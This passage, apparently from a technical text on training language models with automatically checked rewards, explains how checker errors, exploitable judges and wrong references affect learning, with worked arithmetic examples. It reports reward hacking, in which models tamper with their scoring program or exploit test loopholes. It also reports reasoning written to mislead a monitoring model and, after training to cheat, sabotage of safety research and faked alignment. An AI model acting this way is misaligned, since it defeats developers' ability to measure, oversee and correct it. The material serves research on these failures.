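Lower entropy alone can raise accuracy when the most likely answer is already right. In the example sum, lowering the temperature to 0.5 made 75 more likely and the correct answer, 85, less likely. If 85 had been the most likely answer at the start, the same change would have raised accuracy without any information about which answer is correct. This could explain some gains from random scores, but gains from inverted scores need a further explanation, because those scores push the model away from the right answer on average.

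Many experiments in earlier sections used Qwen2.5 models and published maths problems, so some of their gains may have similar causes. Developers can check for this by repeating a run with random scores and by testing the model on questions written after its original training. The second check is easy for arithmetic, because a program can generate as many new sums as needed.

### Correct answers without visible working

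A model doesn't always need written steps to reach an answer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked 13 models for immediate answers to arithmetic questions. In some tests, they placed filler before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained nothing about the particular sum. These are some of the results with counting as the filler:

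| Model | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | With filler | Multi-step arithmetic, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 77.9% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 69.2% | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5 | 42.2% | 39.2% | 11.9% | 13.4% |

Some of the gains from filler may come from giving the network more positions at which to compute before it has to answer. But in one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, filler helped even when the researchers prevented the network from using the question while it processed the filler, so at least part of the benefit must have come from something other than extra work on the problem.

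The models in the table had no special training with filler. Baherwani and colleagues then trained Qwen3-235B on the two arithmetic tasks, scoring only its final answers. In the multiplication run, the model soon settled on a few kinds of filler, such as colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet. Its arithmetic improved, but filler gave no lasting advantage when they tested the trained model, so this training didn't teach it to make better use of filler.

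Models can multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps, so correct written steps don't prove that the model used them to find the answer. This limits what CoT-Pass@K can show about a model's method.

In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a higher score if its answer was right and its working misled an untrained copy. The model learned to write some responses that stated the correct answer early, followed it with "wait" or "however", argued for a wrong conclusion, and then gave the correct answer anyway. An ordinary correctness score doesn't explicitly reward misleading text as this one did, but it would still give such a response full marks because it checks only the final answer.

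## When the score rises but the answers do not improve

A score measures what the checker accepts, which isn't always what the developer wants. Verma mentions a training run in which the score climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Whether a checker's mistakes cause this depends mostly on whether they are random or follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Random errors

Suppose a checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, regardless of what else the response contains. In the example sum, the average score is then 0.20a + 0.80b, so the average change in the logit of 85 is

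0.20 × (a − 0.20a − 0.80b) = 0.16 × (a − b)

With a perfect checker it was 0.16. The changes for the wrong answers shrink by the same factor, a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the model learns at 0.6 times the speed it would with a perfect checker. If the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the average change is zero, and if it accepts wrong ones more often, training makes the model worse.

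The errors also make single updates noisier. With these values of a and b and no baseline, it takes about three times as many trials to estimate the push on 85 with the same relative precision.

Rad and colleagues derive the same factor for GRPO, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which the checker's errors change. The table compares two checkers with an index of 0.6, one that only rejects right answers by mistake and one that only accepts wrong ones. The figures are learning speeds in very large groups, as a share of the speed with a perfect checker:

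| Accuracy | Rejects 40% of right answers | Accepts 40% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

When right answers are rare, false acceptances do much more harm than false rejections, because they outnumber the few real successes. Near the end of training, false rejections do more harm.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped the test results at chosen rates. Each figure is an average of five runs of 1,410 updates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

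| Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Index | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning reversed at the point the theory predicts, but an index of −0.1 did far more damage than such a small value suggests. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and scored 0, lowering the index further.

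The two runs with an index of 0.3 differ because their checkers make different kinds of error. Rad and colleagues link this difference to their result that the remaining error eventually shrinks like 1 ÷ t² if the checker never rejects a right answer, and like 1 ÷ t if it sometimes does. But that result favours the checker that did worse. The learning speeds above are a better explanation, since accuracy stayed below 20% in both runs, and false acceptances harm learning more at that level.

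Rad and colleagues sum up their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors delay the final result without changing it as long as the index is positive. Their runs were too short to confirm this, and according to the theory it does not hold for training with a KL penalty. By the formula in the earlier section, with β = 1 the probability of 85 can rise from 0.20 to 0.40 with a perfect checker, but only to 0.31 with an index of 0.6, however long training lasts.

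Models differ in how much checker error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. In one of these, Lv and colleagues reversed the scores on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on 500 MATH problems. With correct scores, it reached 75.85%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the scores on 30% of questions, although the index was still 0.4.

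When real checkers reject correct answers over formatting details, the trained model performs moderately worse. Xu and colleagues raised the final result from 51.82 to 54.46 by correcting these rejections.

A developer who knows a and b can also correct the scores by replacing each one with

(score − b) ÷ (a − b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, an accepted answer gets 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. GRPO would cancel this correction when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* applies its corrections after that step. It also proposes a version that needs only the rate of false rejections, which a small model can estimate by rechecking about a tenth of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this version raised accuracy from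 20.4% to 31.2% when the researchers planted errors that depended on format. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

The stored answers can be wrong too. If the reference for 38 + 47 were 75, the average update would raise the logit of 75 by 0.25 and lower that of 85 by 0.10. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested this by using a model's own wrong answers as references. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Only rechecking the references helped, since correcting for the error rate made no improvement even with the true rate.

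### A checker that reads only the last digit

Suppose a careless developer writes a checker that compares only the last digit of the answer. For 38 + 47 it accepts 85, 75 and 715 and rejects 84, so the average score starts at 0.80. One average update has these effects:

| Answer | Score | Change in logit | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 0.20 × 0.20 = +0.04 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
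| 75 | 1 | 0.50 × 0.20 = +0.10 | 0.500 | 0.535 |
| 84 | 0 | 0.20 × −0.80 = −0.16 | 0.200 | 0.165 |
| 715 | 1 | 0.10 × 0.20 = +0.02 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

The average score rises to 0.835, but accuracy hardly moves. Almost all the probability that 84 loses goes to 75. All three accepted answers have the same advantage, so their logits rise in proportion to how often the model already gives them. Repeating the update makes this worse:

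| Updates | Average score | Accuracy | Probability of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.835 | 0.201 | 0.535 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

After 100 updates the score is nearly perfect, but accuracy has more than halved. Youden's index doesn't reveal this problem, because it stays positive throughout. At the start, the checker accepts every right answer and 75% of wrong ones, so the index is 0.25, and the logit of 85 does rise by exactly a quarter of the usual 0.16. The index predicts learning only when the checker is equally likely to accept each wrong answer, but this checker always accepts the most common mistake.

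In a real model, training on other questions could limit the damage. A last-digit checker still rewards adding the ones column correctly, and the model may already add the tens correctly when there is no carry. But it would not learn to carry from this score.

### Which errors a model learns to use

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in a checker for harder sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 for up to 500 steps, starting from an accuracy of about 0.2.

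| Checker's error | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | slower rise, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | slower rise, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | much slower rise |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | falls almost to zero |

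The models learned to avoid the false rejections. When the checker rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but repeated words in a way that caused errors in the language detector.

False acceptances did more harm. With the tolerance for close answers, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all responses then scored 1, so most groups produced no update. (The earlier section on partial credit describes a related way in which near misses can stall training.)

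The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Responses that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. With "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output, and final accuracy was 0.6%.

To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues measured the average advantage, under a correct checker, of the responses that contain a given phrase. They then trained models with different three-token phrases as the trigger, so that any response containing the trigger scored 1. Accuracy collapsed when the phrase was common at the start and tended to appear with wrong answers, and levelled off too low when it tended to appear with right answers. A phrase that was rare and tended to appear with wrong answers became rarer still and did no harm,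 even though it was rewarded.

Shang and colleagues prove that if a checker mis-scores only answers that the model almost never gives, training goes nearly the same way as it would with correct scores, for a limited time. The guarantee is weak in practice because the maximum starting probability allowed for those answers shrinks exponentially with training time. With separate logits and scores of 1 and 0, keeping the probabilities within 0.01 of their values under correct scores for a single unit of time requires a starting probability below about one in a million.

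A low error rate at the start is therefore poor evidence that a checker is safe. In another of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It made fewer mistakes at first than the version that accepted both, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push the model steadily towards overestimating or underestimating.

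Using a correct checker on every tenth step prevented most of the loss when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing the collapse took a correct checker on every second step. In most cases the models still produced the trigger, but alongside correct working.

### Using the most common answer as the reference

Some developers have no reference answers and use the most common response in the group instead. For the example sum, the most common response would usually be 75, so training would reinforce the mistake of dropping the carry.

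The method works better than this suggests when wrong answers are varied. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the most common answer was right on only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of individual scores were correct. Suppose the most common answer is 75, which is wrong, but the model gives it in only 2 of 16 responses. The other wrong answers still correctly score 0. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, though Gupta and Joshi warn that the model may have already seen those problems.

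Longer runs tend to fail because the method reinforces the most common answer, whether or not it is right. In one run, the share of correct scores fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the average score kept rising. In another, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Obtaining correct references for 20% of the questions prevented this kind of collapse when the researchers chose the questions carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

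### Reward hacking in training and in tests

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It also happens when nobody has deliberately broken the checker that assigns the score, particularly when that checker is a language model.

Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of responses shrank to a stock opening phrase with no answer, because the judge tended to approve it. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a model against a judge specially trained for checking, and the judge's scores diverged from true accuracy around step 450. A rule-based checker made more mistakes than this judge on a fixed set of answers, but the model did not learn to exploit it.

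Models don't exploit every loophole. On a set of short programming problems with incomplete tests, wrong programs that passed raised the training score by 8.37 points. But the share of these programs didn't grow over 800 steps, and accuracy under stricter tests hardly changed. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models began to exploit six after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

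More serious cases arise when the model can change the program that scores it. In an experiment by Wu and others, early attempts to tamper with the scoring failed and became rarer, then returned and succeeded. By the end, one small model tampered with the scoring in 99.9% of its responses and solved 1.2% of the problems. Models can also pick up reward hacking from earlier training. Khalifa and others trained six models on written examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking, and two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

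Gupta and Joshi also cite audits of finished systems. In one, a program searching for loopholes got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of the tasks it sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. In another, 13 leading models exploited the scoring scripts for tasks involving outside tools at rates from 0% to 22.3%. These audits show that loopholes are common and that some models use them, but not whether reinforcement learning taught the models to do so, because nobody compared the models before and after training. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for longer tasks like these.

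The most direct remedy is to repair the checker. In the tests with outside tools, stricter scripts cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. Judges are harder to repair. Further training on the phrases that had fooled one judge cut its average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42. But a new search found other phrases that the retrained judge accepted up to 31% of the time.

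Wu and others instead looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied hacking, and reduced the advantage of responses in which that pattern was strong. This cut the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised accuracy from 1.2% to 12.0%. Only seven of the studies in the survey tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

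### Spread to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. In a November 2025 study of Anthropic's production training, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models trained on programming tasks with exploitable tests went on to sabotage safety research, pretend to share their developers' aims, and reason about harmful goals. The researchers had told the models about the loopholes, so the study is better evidence of the consequences of cheating than of how often it arises unprompted. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results and repeats part of the experiment on a different model.

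Telling the model in its training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case most reliably reduced the spread to broader misalignment. The model still exploited the tests but didn't become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that correct programs failed. As in the original study, the prompt hinted at the loopholes. They measured misconduct with an automated audit and two invented workplace scenarios in which the model could harm people to avoid monitoring or gain influence.

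Misconduct rose as the model began to hack, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Models trained with inoculation prompts also hacked, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack. Repairing the tests also prevented the increase. These comparisons involve four or five runs each, and the results varied between runs. Golechha and others, who also repeated Anthropic's experiment, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so any benefit may depend on the model or the prompt's wording.

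Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection without changing the prompts. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged, and approved of its own hacked responses. Yet after reinforcement learning it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents, with overall misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about hacking are evidently a poor guide to how it will behave after learning to hack.

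### Does the model want a high score?

Reward hacking can happen without the model trying to get high scores. In the last-digit example, the model consists of four logits, which contain no information about the checker, and the update still moves them towards 75.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this is true of policy gradient training in general. The score only multiplies the update, so a high score strengthens whatever processes inside the model produced the response. If the model reached 85 by adding columns, training strengthens column addition. It strengthens a wish for high scores only if that wish helped produce the answer.

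One objection is that training selects for models that score highly, so a model whose goal is a high score should do best. Turner replied that training selects equally for everything that goes along with a high score. If only correct answers score 1, a model whose goal is to answer correctly does just as well. He added that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce people who want that above all else.

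The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts this argument with a reply from the writer Gwern, who says that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods do make the score the target. The clearest cases are systems such as AlphaZero, the game-playing program, which search through possible moves for the ones with the best predicted result. Turner had limited his claim to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't search in this way. Turner and Gwern therefore disagree mainly about future systems, which might learn to plan in a similar way even if trained with a policy gradient.

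A second reply is that today's language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, so a model may reason about how the checker works on its first trial. If that reasoning leads to a high score, the update strengthens it. Turner accepted in 2025 that he had overlooked this possibility, and said that experiments were needed to determine how much it matters. He still distinguishes between finding an unintended way to pass a test, which models often do, and valuing the score for its own sake.

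A test could distinguish a model that has only learned a habit from one that aims at the score. Suppose training with the last-digit checker has taught a model to answer 75, and the developer then tells it that a new checker compares the whole number. A model with only the habit would keep answering 75, while one that aims at the score would try to work out the correct answer, 85. The experiments in this section didn't include such a test, so their evidence is indirect.

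Some of the evidence favours Turner's view. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, rare phrases that guaranteed a perfect score died out when they appeared alongside wrong answers. A model that aimed for a high score would have had reason to use them more. Inoculation prompting changed how models behaved in other settings even though they still hacked and got the same scores, so the score alone can't determine what a model comes to aim at.

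The runs in which hacking failed, faded and then returned are harder to interpret. The model may have been pursuing the score and changed its approach, but reinforcement of an occasional lucky success would produce the same curve. The harmful goals that appeared in the Anthropic study are evidence that training can change a model's aims well beyond the task, but they don't show that the model was pursuing a high score, because sabotaging safety research earned no points in training.
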